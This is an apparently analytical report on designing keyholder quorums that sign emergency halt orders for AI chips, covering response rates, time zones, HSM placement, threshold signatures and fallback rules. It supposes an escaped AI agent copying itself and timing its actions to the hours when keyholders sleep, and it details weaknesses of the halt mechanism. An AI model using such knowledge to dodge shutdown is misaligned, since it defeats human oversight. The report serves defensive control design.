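An hour is a plausible value for τ, but only a guess. Elem and Talmon found medians of 30 to 90 minutes for small groups, roughly in the range of the first three rows. Arbitrum's members gathered faster. If eleven of twelve took the 22 minutes before the October call to respond, τ for joining a call was about ten minutes. But that was one event at a convenient hour, and joining a call is easier than signing.

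### What unanimity costs

The exponential assumption underestimates how long unanimous approval takes, because some people don't answer for a whole day. They may be in surgery, on a long flight, or without their key. If each of twelve keyholders has a 5% chance of being unreachable all day, at least one will be unreachable on 46% of days. Four or more, enough to block a 9-of-12 order, will be unreachable on only about 0.2% of days.

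The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) voided an election in 2025 because a trustee irretrievably lost a private key. Its online voting system had encrypted the ballots and divided the decryption key among three trustees, all of whom had to take part in the count. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that it could not obtain the result, and it started the election again, with voting open until 20 December. According to heise online's *WTF*, the lost ballots represented a month of voting for seven posts.

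The 3-of-3 rule ensured that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes, but the association decided to move to a 2-of-3 rule. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 count fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 count about 0.03% of the time. In exchange, voters have to trust that no two trustees will collude.

The trustees were opening ballots, but the same arithmetic applies to signing a halt order. A lost key would have worse consequences for a chip quorum. The association could ask its members to vote again, with a month's delay and some embarrassment, but a 12-of-12 quorum could not halt anything until somebody replaced the key.

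### Twelve keyholders and the time of day

Suppose a keyholder who is awake signs within an hour with probability 0.9, and one who is asleep does so with probability 0.3. Both figures are illustrative. If all n keyholders have the same probability p, the chance that at least m sign within the hour is

Σ<sub>j=m..n</sub> C(n, j) × p<sup>j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−j</sup>,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n.

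Twelve keyholders in one time zone have a 97% chance of producing nine signatures within an hour by day and a 0.2% chance at night. If they are spread over three zones eight hours apart, so that eight are always awake and four asleep, the chance is always 47%. All eight awake keyholders sign 43% of the time, and at least one of the four sleepers signs 76% of the time, so the chance of both is 33%. Exactly seven awake keyholders and at least two sleepers sign another 13% of the time, and rarer combinations make up the rest.

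| Threshold | One zone, by day | One zone, at night | One zone, average over 24 hours | Three zones, any hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 99.9% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 8 of 12 | 99.6% | 0.9% | 67% | 78% |
| 9 of 12 | 97% | 0.2% | 65% | 47% |

Spreading the keyholders across time zones works far better than keeping them in one zone when the threshold is seven, but worse on average when it is nine. With a threshold of nine, a single-zone group almost always succeeds during its sixteen waking hours, while a spread-out group is short of people at every hour of the day.

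An average over the day is the right measure for accidents, which can happen at any time, but not for an agent or attacker that can choose when to act. Against a single-zone quorum, such an opponent would wait until the keyholders were in bed, when there is almost no chance of a halt within the hour. Spreading the keyholders across three evenly spaced time zones would leave it no good hour to choose, which is a strong reason to do so and to lower the threshold to match.

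Waiting longer helps a great deal if sleepers keep responding at the same rate. The spread-out group would then reach nine signatures within two hours 92% of the time. But someone who has silenced their phone will probably sleep through every call until morning. If none of the four sleepers can be woken, the group can't get more than eight signatures.

### A threshold below the number awake

One simple rule based on these numbers is to keep the threshold below the lowest number of keyholders awake at any hour. If eight are awake, a threshold of nine depends on waking somebody. A threshold of eight can be met without waking anyone only if all eight sign, while a threshold of seven can be met even if one of them is in a meeting or on a plane.

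If the designers want nine signatures to protect against abuse, they can enlarge the group instead. With fifteen keyholders, five in each zone, ten would always be awake and the group would reach nine signatures within the hour 93% of the time, while a thief would still need nine keys.

Some blockchain practice fits this rule. Lewellen suggests that a council might need a simple majority, or seven of twelve members, to pause a service and a higher threshold to change its software. Arbitrum's emergency council needs nine. The foundation behind it also proposed raising the threshold for non-emergency actions from seven signatures to nine, according to ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP Smart Contract Security Audit*. In the exponential model, that change lengthens the mean wait by about 55%. The delay does little harm to a planned upgrade but would matter more in an emergency halt.

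Real capitals are not spaced evenly at eight-hour intervals. Suppose four keyholders live in each of Washington, Brussels and Beijing and sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. local time. In December, their sleeping hours overlap as follows.

| Hours (UTC) | Capitals asleep | 7 of 12 within an hour | 9 of 12 within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–15:00 | None | 99.9% | 97% |
| 22:00–23:00 and 04:00–06:00 | Two | 35% | 4% |
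| The other 18 hours | One | 94% | 47% |

For three hours a day, only four keyholders are awake, and even the 7-of-12 quorum will probably fail. An attacker who knew where the keyholders lived could work out those hours in a few minutes. Moving the American keyholders to Los Angeles and the European ones to London would remove the overlap in sleeping hours in winter, because those cities and Beijing are exactly eight hours apart. In summer, the London and Beijing keyholders would still be asleep at the same time for an hour.

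Governments could also remove the effect of time zones by staffing a duty desk for every key around the clock. If each of the twelve desks answered with probability 0.9, a 9-of-12 quorum would succeed 97% of the time at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so each desk needs at least five people to cover holidays and illness, or about sixty people across all twelve. Lewellen describes a similar arrangement, in which a member organization holds its seat through its own multisignature and keeps several people on call. The officer on duty must also have authority to sign without first getting a minister's approval.

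### How people have answered real alerts

Measured response rates are often below 0.9, even for official contact points. The Pan American Health Organization runs a yearly test of the offices that governments in the Americas use to report international health emergencies. In December 2024, 24 of 35 countries (69%) answered an email within an hour, 32 (91%) within a day and 34 within 36 hours. An email is easier to overlook than a phone call, so these figures may understate how quickly a duty desk could respond. But these offices exist to receive urgent messages, and their governments had years of practice with the test.

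Doctors in a department at Beaujon Hospital near Paris tested their alert system before the 2024 Olympic Games. More than 80% of the department's 44 physicians responded to messages by day, but only 3%, or one or two people, responded at night because their phones were on silent (Lamamri, David and colleagues, 2025, *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games*). The system could not override silent mode, so the doctors concluded that they would have to telephone people directly at night.

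Putting these rates into the calculation gives much lower odds.

| Chance that a keyholder signs within an hour | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve at 0.9 (duty desks) | 99.9% | 97% |
| Eight awake at 0.9, four asleep at 0.3 | 94% | 47% |
| All twelve at 0.69 (health offices) | 86% | 45% |
| Eight awake at 0.8, four asleep at 0.03 (hospital) | 54% | 2% |

If keyholders responded at the hospital's rates, setting the threshold one below the number awake would not be enough. The highest threshold that would succeed at least 90% of the time is five signatures. The comparison is imperfect because judging evidence takes longer than answering a message, but a dedicated phone reaches people more easily than a hospital chat group does.

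Volunteer response to cardiac arrests varies widely between programs. The literature review *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports acceptance rates for the same app of 15% in England's East Midlands and 38% in Australia and New Zealand. On the Danish island of Langeland, where volunteers train rigorously and renew their certificates every year, the response rate was 96%. Keyholders who train and drill regularly might do as well, though the review presents the link with training as a hypothesis.

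Night alarms to volunteer cardiac arrest responders succeed surprisingly often. *Increased bystander intervention when volunteer responders attend out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* found that volunteers accepted fewer alarms at night than by day, but still accepted more than four times as many as they missed. This is probably because one willing volunteer is enough. If five sleeping people each respond with probability 0.3, at least one does so 83% of the time, but all five do so only 0.2% of the time. A quorum has to wake many people at once, so it benefits less from a long call list.

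Better response rates also justify a higher threshold, according to a model of bitcoin storage. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, consider an owner who wants to keep a thief out without being locked out. Let f be the fraction of keys that must sign. They assume that the owner can gather enough keys with probability 1 − (a/2)f² and the thief with probability 1 − (b/2)f². The owner loses everything if locked out, and half on average if both can sign. The fraction that minimizes the expected loss is then

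f = √((b − a)/(ab)).

With the example values a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best fraction is 0.77, or about nine keys of twelve. If the owner's access becomes less reliable and a rises to 1.5, the best fraction falls to 0.52, or about six of twelve. If access becomes more reliable and a falls to 0.8, the best fraction rises to 0.92, or eleven of twelve. Duty desks would also lower a, so governments that pay for them can require more keys, which protects better against theft.

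The model applies only loosely to halts. It ignores time, so a signature that arrives the next morning counts as much as one that arrives within the hour. It also weights a lockout and a theft equally, whereas missing a real emergency could do far more harm than a short wrongful halt, which would favour a lower threshold. And it treats 3-of-4 and 9-of-12 as equivalent, although their odds differ. If each person answers with probability 0.9, 3-of-4 succeeds 95% of the time and 9-of-12 succeeds 97%. At 0.6, the figures are 48% and 23%. With the same threshold fraction, larger groups do better when each person's probability of answering is above that fraction, and worse when it isn't.

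### Governments that fall silent together

All these calculations treat the keyholders as independent, but a government can silence all of its keyholders at once, however alert they are.

Suppose twelve keyholders at staffed desks belong to three blocs of four. Each bloc's leadership consents in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and a bloc that doesn't consent signs nothing. A 9-of-12 order, which needs signatures from all three blocs, now succeeds within the hour 71% of the time, down from 97%. A 7-of-12 order can survive the loss of one bloc if at least seven of the other eight keyholders sign, and it succeeds 93% of the time. Most of the delay in the 9-of-12 order comes from bloc leaders not consenting in time, so better communications would barely help.

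A rule could also count blocs directly. If each of the three blocs has a 90% chance of consenting in time, all three do so 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73), and at least two do so 97% of the time. The gap widens when one bloc has a reason to refuse. If that bloc's chance of consenting falls to 50%, all three consent 41% of the time and at least two do so 90% of the time. Requiring only two blocs is faster, but no single bloc then has a veto.

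Time zones lower the odds further when each bloc is in its own zone. If signers sleep at night, a rule that accepts any six of the twelve signatures is met within the hour 99% of the time. The bloc rule described earlier, which needs two signatures from each bloc, succeeds only about 35% of the time, because that is how often the sleeping bloc produces two signatures.

Governments could fix much of this by posting some keyholders abroad, perhaps in embassies. If each bloc kept two of its four keyholders in its home time zone and posted one in each of the other two zones, the order would have an 87% chance of succeeding at any hour, with the same number of keyholders and required signatures. This works only if keyholders abroad can sign while officials in the capital are asleep.

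Lewellen advises councils not to have too many signers in one jurisdiction, and to adopt a travel policy because travel can make members unavailable. Both measures reduce the risk that several signers will be unreachable for the same reason. If seven of the twelve keyholders attended the same AI summit, one power cut or one long flight home could block the order, even if each of them is usually easy to reach.

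### Measurements that would replace the guesses

The most useful number to measure is probably the response rate of keyholders who are awake. For a 7-of-12 quorum spread over three time zones, lowering that rate from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the chance of success from 94% to 78%. Lowering the response rate of sleeping keyholders from 0.3 to 0.03 cuts it less, from 94% to 83%. Organizers with time for only a few drills should therefore run most of them during the keyholders' working day and evening.

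Each reply time should be recorded with the keyholder's local hour, rather than reported as a single average. A hundred night calls would be enough to estimate a true rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points.

Some of this information may already exist in the records of ConvEx-1, an exercise the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, runs to test whether governments can respond to an emergency alert at any hour. Each government's designated authority must contact the agency's emergency centre within a set time. The reply times, sorted by local hour, would be a better starting point than 0.9 and 0.3, because the people answering are government duty officers. They would not show how likely officials are to consent to a halt, since a contact test doesn't require anyone to stop anything.

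To detect correlation between keyholders' responses, organizers need to know how many people answered each alert. If twelve people answer independently with probability 0.9, the number who reply will average 10.8 and usually vary by about one from drill to drill. If all twelve answer in nine drills and nobody answers in the tenth, on a public holiday that several of their countries share, the average is also 10.8, but there would be no quorum on that holiday.

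## Where the signing devices sit and how signatures are combined

Once a keyholder agrees to sign, the remaining delay depends on where the key is. In the imagined incident, the London keyholder drove for 45 minutes to a secure building, and software then combined the five signatures in seconds. A quorum could keep its key in one HSM that keyholders travel to, place an HSM near each keyholder in advance, or give every keyholder a signing device to carry.

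### Travelling to one HSM

The internet's root signing key, which protects the domain name system that translates names such as example.org into network addresses, is a well-documented case of people traveling to a key. IANA, the organization that manages the key, keeps copies in HSMs at two guarded facilities, in California and Virginia. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven officers from separate outside organizations must activate an HSM, and nobody may take a device that holds the live key out of a facility.

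The officers therefore fly in from around the world for a signing ceremony every three months. Pavez (2019), who managed the keys, announced in September 2019 that the next February's ceremony would take place on the 12th, with the 13th in reserve. On 11 February, staff found that they could not open one of the safes. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, postponed a ceremony for the first time in ten years. Davies's *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) and later notices by Davies give this sequence, in UTC:

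- 12 February, 21:00: the planned start passes with the safe still shut.
- 14 February: work on the safe begins.
- 15 February, 18:00: a second planned start passes.
- 15 February, 22:10: the safe is open, and workers are fitting a new lock.
- 16 February, about 00:00: the ceremony can begin, 75 hours late.

One of the officers tells the story in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The lock failed while technicians were trying to replace it, so a locksmith had to drill into the safe, which took two days instead of the expected few hours. Three officers, the minimum, were able to stay. If one of them had flown home, IANA would have had to postpone the ceremony or hold it at the other facility. Officers can't always travel, and in April 2020 staff stood in for four who had sent in their safe-deposit keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key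 ceremony* (2020).

The delay did no harm because IANA signs well in advance. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), at least 33 days of signatures would remain if officers arrived at a ceremony and found the key permanently lost. The plan aims to restore essential functions, including signing, within 48 hours. A quorum with the same target for AI chips would be far too slow to stop an agent that is copying itself.

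If the seven keyholders in the imagined incident had to meet at one HSM in Brussels, the journey would take roughly 12 hours from Washington, 13 from Delhi and 15 from Beijing, including four hours to get to and from airports. If aircraft were waiting and everyone left at 04:00, the fifth keyholder would arrive from Beijing at about 19:00. Anyone who had to wait for a scheduled flight could easily arrive a day later.

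Governments could avoid the flights by posting deputies to Brussels permanently. The deputies would then all sleep at the same hours, and one power cut or a hostile host government could stop all of them from using the HSM.

### Keeping a device within reach

If each government has its own HSM, nobody needs to fly, and a keyholder can save time by driving to the HSM during the discussion. The London keyholder finished checking the request at 04:35, joined a discussion that lasted until 05:15, and signed at 06:00. By setting off at 04:35 and joining the discussion over a secure phone, the keyholder could have signed at about 05:20.

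A government will probably want more than one officer to approve each use of its HSM. If a desk has two officers on duty, each available with probability 0.9, and both must approve, the desk answers 81% of the time. The chance that at least nine of twelve desks sign then falls from 97%, with one officer per desk, to 82%. If each desk has three officers on duty and any two can approve, the chance rises above 99.9%. This arrangement costs more money, but it is both safer and more reliable than having one officer per desk.

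Keyholders who carry their signing devices also avoid the drive to a secure site. But a carried device is easier to lose or steal than one kept in a guarded building, and the person carrying it is easier to threaten. Attackers can sometimes misuse a device without stealing it. In the Radiant theft, malware on the signers' computers displayed harmless transactions while their hardware wallets signed malicious ones. Portable devices are therefore better suited to authorizing a short halt that expires than an order with no end date.

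Keyholders can also use portable devices to approve a signature that a distant HSM makes. *Authorization Policy*, documentation from the HSM maker Securosys, describes rules that control each use of a key. In one example, a key can sign only if two of five board members or four of seven security officers approve, each with their own private key. A chip would then receive one ordinary signature from the HSM. Keyholders can act faster this way, but they have to trust whoever guards the HSM not to unplug it.

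Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a similar quorum for managing a customer's HSMs. Administrators approve an operation by signing a challenge, preferably with a key on a physical token, and Google advises them to register at least one spare. Disabling the whole installation requires a quorum and makes every key in it unavailable. This is a commercial precedent for a multi-party stop, but it blocks access to keys rather than halting computation.

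| Arrangement | Time to reach the key in the imagined incident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One HSM in Brussels | About 15 hours, with aircraft waiting | One building and one host government |
| An HSM near each keyholder | Up to 45 minutes | Seven sites to guard and staff |
| A device each keyholder carries | A minute or two | Theft, loss and threats |
| One HSM, approved remotely with carried devices | A minute or two | All of the above except the travel |

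### One key or twelve on the chip

Under a 9-of-12 rule, a multisignature requires the chip to store twelve public keys and check nine signatures, while a threshold signature requires it to store only one public key and check one signature.

Liquid, a network for moving bitcoin, showed the cost of the multisignature in practice. When Ruffing, Jin and Nick, in *ROAST*, described it, an 11-of-15 group controlled its funds, and every withdrawal had to publish all fifteen public keys and eleven signatures. For a chip the cost depends on the signature scheme. Regenscheid (2026), of the US standards agency NIST, lists the sizes for ECDSA, a scheme in wide use, and for ML-DSA-44, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Multiplying those sizes by the number of keys and signatures gives:

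| Scheme for a 9-of-12 quorum | Public keys on the chip | Signatures in each order |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, multisignature | 768 bytes | 576 bytes |
| ECDSA, threshold signature | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44, multisignature | 15,744 bytes | 21,780 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44, threshold signature | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |

A data centre network can deliver 22 kilobytes to a chip almost instantly, so none of the options in these rows would slow a halt. Size matters more for a design like Petrie's, which scatters 10,000 security blocks across the chip. If each block stored twelve ML-DSA-44 keys, the chip would need 157 megabytes for keys alone. Each block could instead store a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole list and receive the keys with each licence, but it would still have to check nine signatures.

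Multisignatures have advantages that the table leaves out. Keyholders sign separately, without exchanging messages, so a missing keyholder can't invalidate the others' signatures. Anyone can see who signed, and governments would want to know this after a wrongful halt. A chip could also enforce the bloc rule, under which two keyholders from each of three blocs must sign. A single threshold signature can't show that the rule was met, but a chip could check three of them, one per bloc, if each bloc had its own key and a 2-of-4 rule for using it.

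### FROST and the signer who drops out

FROST is one of the best-known ways to make a threshold signature. Komlo and Goldberg (2020), in *FROST*, built it on the Schnorr signature, which a single signer makes as follows. The signer has a private key s and a public key Y = g<sup>s</sup>, in a mathematical group where computing g<sup>s</sup> is easy and working back to s is infeasible for today's computers. To sign an order, the signer picks a random secret k, publishes R = g<sup>k</sup>, and calculates

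z = k + c × s,

where c is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of R, Y and the order. The signature consists of R and z. Anyone can check it by testing whether g<sup>z</sup> = R × Y<sup>c</sup>.

In FROST, nobody holds the private key s. Each keyholder has one point on a secret curve that meets the vertical axis at s, and any m points determine the curve. In a 2-of-3 example, the curve is the line 5 + 3x, the private key is 5, and the three shares are 8, 11 and 14. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the key as 2 × 8 − 1 × 11 = 5, and holders 1 and 3 can recover it as 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 14 = 5. Holder 1's multiplier changes from 2 to 1.5 because it depends on who else takes part.

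The devices never actually add up the key in this way. Each one applies its multiplier inside its own part of the signature, in two rounds:

1. Each of the nine signers picks two random secrets, d and e, and sends g<sup>d</sup> and g<sup>e</sup> to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends all nine the order and the complete list of these values. Each device checks the order, calculates the shared R and the hash c, and returns z<sub>i</sub> = d<sub>i</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>c.

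Here s<sub>i</sub> is the signer's share and λ<sub>i</sub> is the multiplier. The value ρ<sub>i</sub> is a hash of the signer's number, the order and the list, which stops an attacker from combining responses from different signing sessions. The coordinator adds the nine responses to get z. It can check each response separately to identify a signer who sends a bad one.

If the ninth signer stops responding after the first round, the other eight responses are useless. The shared R already includes the ninth signer's random values, and nobody else knows the secrets behind them. A tenth keyholder can't take the ninth's place, because a different group would change R and everyone's multipliers. The coordinator has to start again with a new list of signers.

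Signers can complete the first round in advance by publishing a stock of random values, so that in an emergency each device receives one message and sends one back. Komlo and Goldberg warn that a device must never use the same secrets twice, because reuse can expose its share of the key. Restoring an HSM from an old backup could cause this, so the backup should leave out the stock.

### How ROAST gets round a silent signer

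A coordinator who doesn't know which keyholders will finish could start a separate FROST session for every possible group of nine. Twelve keyholders can form 220 such groups. Liquid's 11-of-15 rule allows 1,365 groups, according to Ruffing's talk *ROAST*, which describes a method that needs far fewer sessions.

ROAST runs FROST sessions under one restriction: a signer who has not yet answered in one session can't join another. Each signer who does answer sends fresh random values along with the response, and so is immediately ready for the next session. Suppose all twelve keyholders say they will sign, but three are secretly trying to block the order:

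1. The coordinator picks nine of the twelve. One saboteur is among them and goes silent, while the other eight respond.
2. Those eight and the three left out make eleven available signers. The coordinator picks nine of them, and a second saboteur goes silent.
3. Ten signers are now available. The third saboteur joins the next session and stalls it.
4. The nine honest keyholders remain, and their session produces the signature.

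Each saboteur can hold up only one session, so a 9-of-12 quorum never needs more than four. In general, an m-of-n quorum needs at most n − m + 1 sessions, which is also the number of keyholders it takes to block a signature. The coordinator can't forge a signature but can stall the process. Ruffing suggests running several coordinators at once. If four of the twelve keyholders act as coordinators and at least nine keyholders are honest, at least one coordinator must be honest.

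Ruffing and colleagues tested ROAST with a coordinator in San Francisco and the signers on a server in Frankfurt. An 11-of-15 group produced a signature in about a second, even when four faulty signers worked together to disrupt it. A 67-of-100 group with 33 disruptive signers took seven seconds. In *ROAST in Rust*, Schacher (2024) built a separate version and found it slower than FROST but much more likely to finish when some signers misbehave.

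Those signers were programs that answered automatically. If a person had to approve each session, four sessions could require four rounds of phone calls. A keyholder should therefore approve the order once and let the device join as many sessions for that order as needed. The coordinator should also pick only devices whose keyholders have already approved. Otherwise, a device that is online while its keyholder sleeps could take part in the first round and then stall the second.

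### Replacing keyholders when the key is in silicon

A chip may run for years, during which governments will join the agreement, leave it or lose keys. With a multisignature, the chip stores the twelve public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. Designers could treat those as master keys for a list of current keyholders, which nine master signatures could change. A chip that missed the update would ignore halt orders from the new keyholders and still accept orders from the old ones.

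IANA faces a milder version of this problem with the servers that look up internet names. If it lost the root key, it would publish a new one and give the servers' operators at least 30 days to install it before putting it into use. An operator whose server missed the change would notice at once because the server would stop working, whereas a chip with an outdated list would run normally and its owner would have little reason to complain.

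Threshold signatures make it easier to replace keyholders. The current keyholders can run a protocol that gives a new group fresh shares of the same private key, so the public key in the chip remains valid. However, nine old shares would still produce a valid signature unless at least four of the twelve original holders delete theirs. Governments would want HSMs that can prove the deletion, since a departing member's promise is hard to check.

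The same flexibility would let nine keyholders issue new shares under a 5-of-9 rule, and no chip would detect that halting it had become easier. A multisignature rule in the circuit can't change in this way. Google Cloud's system for managing HSMs is in between, since the existing quorum can add members but nobody can change the required number of approvals after setup, according to *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*.

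### Quantum-resistant threshold signing in 2026

FROST is secure only as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. A large quantum computer could do that, and an attacker could then forge a halt without any keyholders. Unlike software, a chip with a fixed key and a fixed signature-checking circuit can't switch to a safer scheme.

ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant standard that NIST published in 2024, works for single signers, and nobody has yet standardized a threshold version. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) called for designs for threshold signing and related methods. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) scheduled the full submissions for October, but NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines after the last round of preview talks in the middle of that month.

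The previews include suitable candidates. Among the 60 entries, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS are threshold versions of ML-DSA, and ATMACA is a threshold version of FALCON, another quantum-resistant scheme. Two teams, Haystack and TALH, use hash-based signatures. The teams behind Mithril and TALUS report patents or pending patents that may apply, which could deter chip makers. Full submissions must include a specification, working code and test results, so a standard is probably years away.

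A designer who had to finalize a circuit today would therefore do better with an ML-DSA multisignature, which takes more space on the chip but which keyholders can use now, without a protocol that NIST is still evaluating. If a threshold version of ML-DSA produces ordinary ML-DSA signatures, as these teams intend, the same circuit could later check signatures against a single group key, provided the designer reserves a place for that key.

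Larger signatures take longer to read over the phone, which a keyholder could do if the internet connection failed during an emergency. At one character a second, a 64-byte signature, written as 128 characters, would take about two minutes, and an ML-DSA-44 signature would take about 80 minutes.

### What a keyholder checks before signing

FROST's security proof assumes that every signer checks the message before signing it. For a halt order, that means checking the exact text that the chips will obey, because the chips would accept a valid signature even if the text were wrong.

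| Part of the order | What the keyholder expects | A dangerous alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop computation | Disable the chips permanently |
| Scope | Chips in the named data centres | Every chip, including those that run hospital systems |
| Expiry | 12 hours after the chip accepts the order | No end date |
| Serial number | One higher than the last order's | The highest number the chip can store |

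If chips reject any order whose sequence number is no higher than that of the last order they accepted, then accepting an order with the maximum number would make them ignore every later halt. An attacker could slip that number into a genuine halt order, and that halt would still appear to work.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft standard, would prevent some of these substitutions. Each approver signs a fingerprint of the exact action and of the policy that governs it, so a signature for one order can't count towards another. The system also rejects two approvals from the same device, even under different names. It doesn't assess whether the action is wise, and the fingerprint doesn't protect an approver who signs without reading.

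As in the Radiant theft, a keyholder's laptop could display one order and pass another to the HSM. The device that holds the key should display the four fields itself, or the keyholders should compare the order's fingerprint aloud on their call.

### Preparing and rehearsing the order

Engineers could avoid the kind of preparation that delayed Arbitrum's council by writing a small set of halt orders in advance. Three scopes (one data centre, one country and all chips) combined with three durations would give nine standard orders. Lawyers and engineers could debate each one for months beforehand. In an emergency, keyholders would check only which order was chosen, the names filled into it and the serial number, which should take a few minutes.

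Standard orders could also make a halt too broad. If an agent has escaped to two data centres in different countries and no standard order covers exactly those two, keyholders in a hurry may choose the order that halts all chips. A standard order with a list of locations to fill in would solve this, but keyholders would have more text to check.

Keyholders could sign a standard order beforehand and keep the signature in a sealed envelope. A deputy could then send it without touching the HSM, and a thief who stole nine envelopes could trigger only that one halt, once. But if all the envelopes were in one safe, anyone who opened it could halt the chips alone. Once the chips accepted any later order, the signatures in the envelopes would be unusable, because the serial number on the order they signed would be too low.

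Rehearsals show whether people can still find their devices and remember their passwords. The Amazon Web Services announcement *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests that check whether approvers are active and reachable, and recommended one every 90 days. A rehearsal for chips should also occasionally include an order with the wrong scope or no expiry. If nine keyholders sign it, they are signing quickly without checking the order.

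### How long an approval stays valid

A request that never expires is dangerous because a thief could supply the last missing signature weeks later. Commercial systems set different time limits. AWS requests lapse after 24 hours, and not responding counts as rejection, according to *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. Google Cloud also allows 24 hours, but the operation must be both approved and carried out in that time. At Fireblocks, which stores digital assets, approvals by the administrators' quorum expire after seven days, according to *Approval and signing notification expiration*.

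In CloudHSM, another AWS service, an approval covers one operation and becomes invalid if the requester logs out or loses the network connection. That rule would be a poor fit for an emergency where an agent may be attacking the network. Securosys lets customers set a separate start and end time for each way of approving an operation.

Schrock's draft has the tightest default, which requires all signatures within 15 minutes of the first. In the imagined incident, four keyholders signed soon after 05:15 and the fifth at 06:00, so the order would have failed, and the four would have had to sign again once the London keyholder reached the HSM. The draft also makes refusals final. A keyholder who refused a request at 03:50 because the evidence was thin could not reverse that decision at 05:00, and the developer would have to send a new request.

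For a halt order, a signing window of about four hours seems a reasonable compromise. In the exponential model, a 9-of-12 quorum with an average signing time of one hour finishes within two hours 90% of the time, so four hours leaves room for slower responses at night. With a 24-hour window, an order with eight signatures by 05:30 could still take effect the next morning, long after engineers had contained the agent, if a keyholder who had missed the news added the ninth.

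Google Cloud lets administrators cancel a proposal until somebody starts to carry it out. Nobody can recall a signature once it has left a keyholder's device, so the order should state the latest time a chip may accept it. The chip then needs a clock that its operator can't change, or the operator could make a fresh order look expired.

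## What happens when too few keyholders answer

In the imagined incident, the order went through because the London keyholder woke at 04:15 UTC. If that keyholder had slept through every call, the keyholders in Tokyo, Beijing, Delhi and Washington would still have been ready to sign at 05:15, but they would have been one signature short of the threshold of five. The Brussels keyholder would have woken next, at about 06:00. If checking the request, discussing it and reaching the signing device had then taken as long as it did in London, the order would have been complete at about 07:45.

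A fallback quorum gives the keyholders a second way to produce a valid signature when the first stalls. The table shows four designs applied to the same night.

| Fallback | What happens that night | Order complete | Time saved | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named deputy | London's deputy is on night duty and signs | 05:15 | 2 h 30 min | Two people can cast each keyholder's vote |
| Reserve panel | Two extra keyholders, in Los Angeles and Canberra, may sign from 04:30 | 05:15 | 2 h 30 min | Allies can open the panel by staying silent |
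| Threshold that drops | Four signatures are enough from 04:30 | 05:15 | 2 h 30 min | A thief needs fewer keys |
| Order signed in advance | Two custodians release a stored order | 04:15 | 3 h 30 min | Two custodians can halt the chips |

With a deputy, a reserve panel or a lower threshold, the order is ready as soon as the discussion ends at 05:15, so the missing keyholder no longer delays it. A fallback that starts too late can still hold up the order. If the threshold dropped after three hours instead of one, the four keyholders would have to wait until 06:30.

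### Deputies and the 2020 root-key ceremony

Each keyholder could name a deputy with a separate signing device, and the chip would count only one signature per pair. In the earlier example, twelve keyholders live in three evenly spaced time zones. If each deputy lives near the keyholder and is equally likely to answer, independently of the keyholder, the chance that a pair signs within an hour rises from 90% to 99% when both are awake and from 30% to 51% when both are asleep. The chance of collecting nine signatures within the hour then rises from 47% to 92%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a deputy in the same city has the same nights, holidays and power cuts.

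Deputies also give a thief two devices to attack for each vote. If thefts are rare and independent, this makes stealing nine votes about 500 times as likely (2<sup>9</sup> = 512), although the initial probability is tiny. A more ordinary danger is that a developer refused by a keyholder could call the deputy instead. Governments would need a rule that a refusal by either person is final for that request.

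The internet's root key is a real case of substitution for missing keyholders. By April 2020 the pandemic had made it hard for officers to fly in and unlock the hardware security module (HSM). ICANN, which manages the key, had known about the problem since February, according to its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Its facilities could operate with fewer officers than usual in a disaster, but Davies (2020) acknowledged in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the conditions for doing so "had not been well defined".

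ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out a ladder of options, with a more senior decision-maker at each step down.

| Option | Who could abandon it | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| A. Normal ceremony in Virginia with at least three officers | The president of the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA | 23 April, the planned date |
| B. Only officers who live in the US, on a new date | ICANN's president | 8 May |
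| C. Staff from the Los Angeles area, without officers in the room | ICANN's board | 19 June |
| D. Stop signing the root zone, at high risk of widespread outages | None: last resort | Signatures would run out in July |

ICANN had four of the seven officers wrap their safe-deposit keys in opaque material and send them in tamper-evident bags, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*. Four staff members near Los Angeles received the bags separately and kept them sealed until the ceremony, so that each officer could check the key on camera. Seven people carried out the ceremony in California on 23 April, while the absent officers watched over a private video call and could interrupt.

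The substitution worked, but it made the quorum less independent. Employees of one organization had replaced officers from separate organizations, who could now object to a misuse of the key but not physically prevent it. When IANA published its options in March, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN tried to limit the damage by consulting the officers, keeping an outside auditor and streaming the ceremony.

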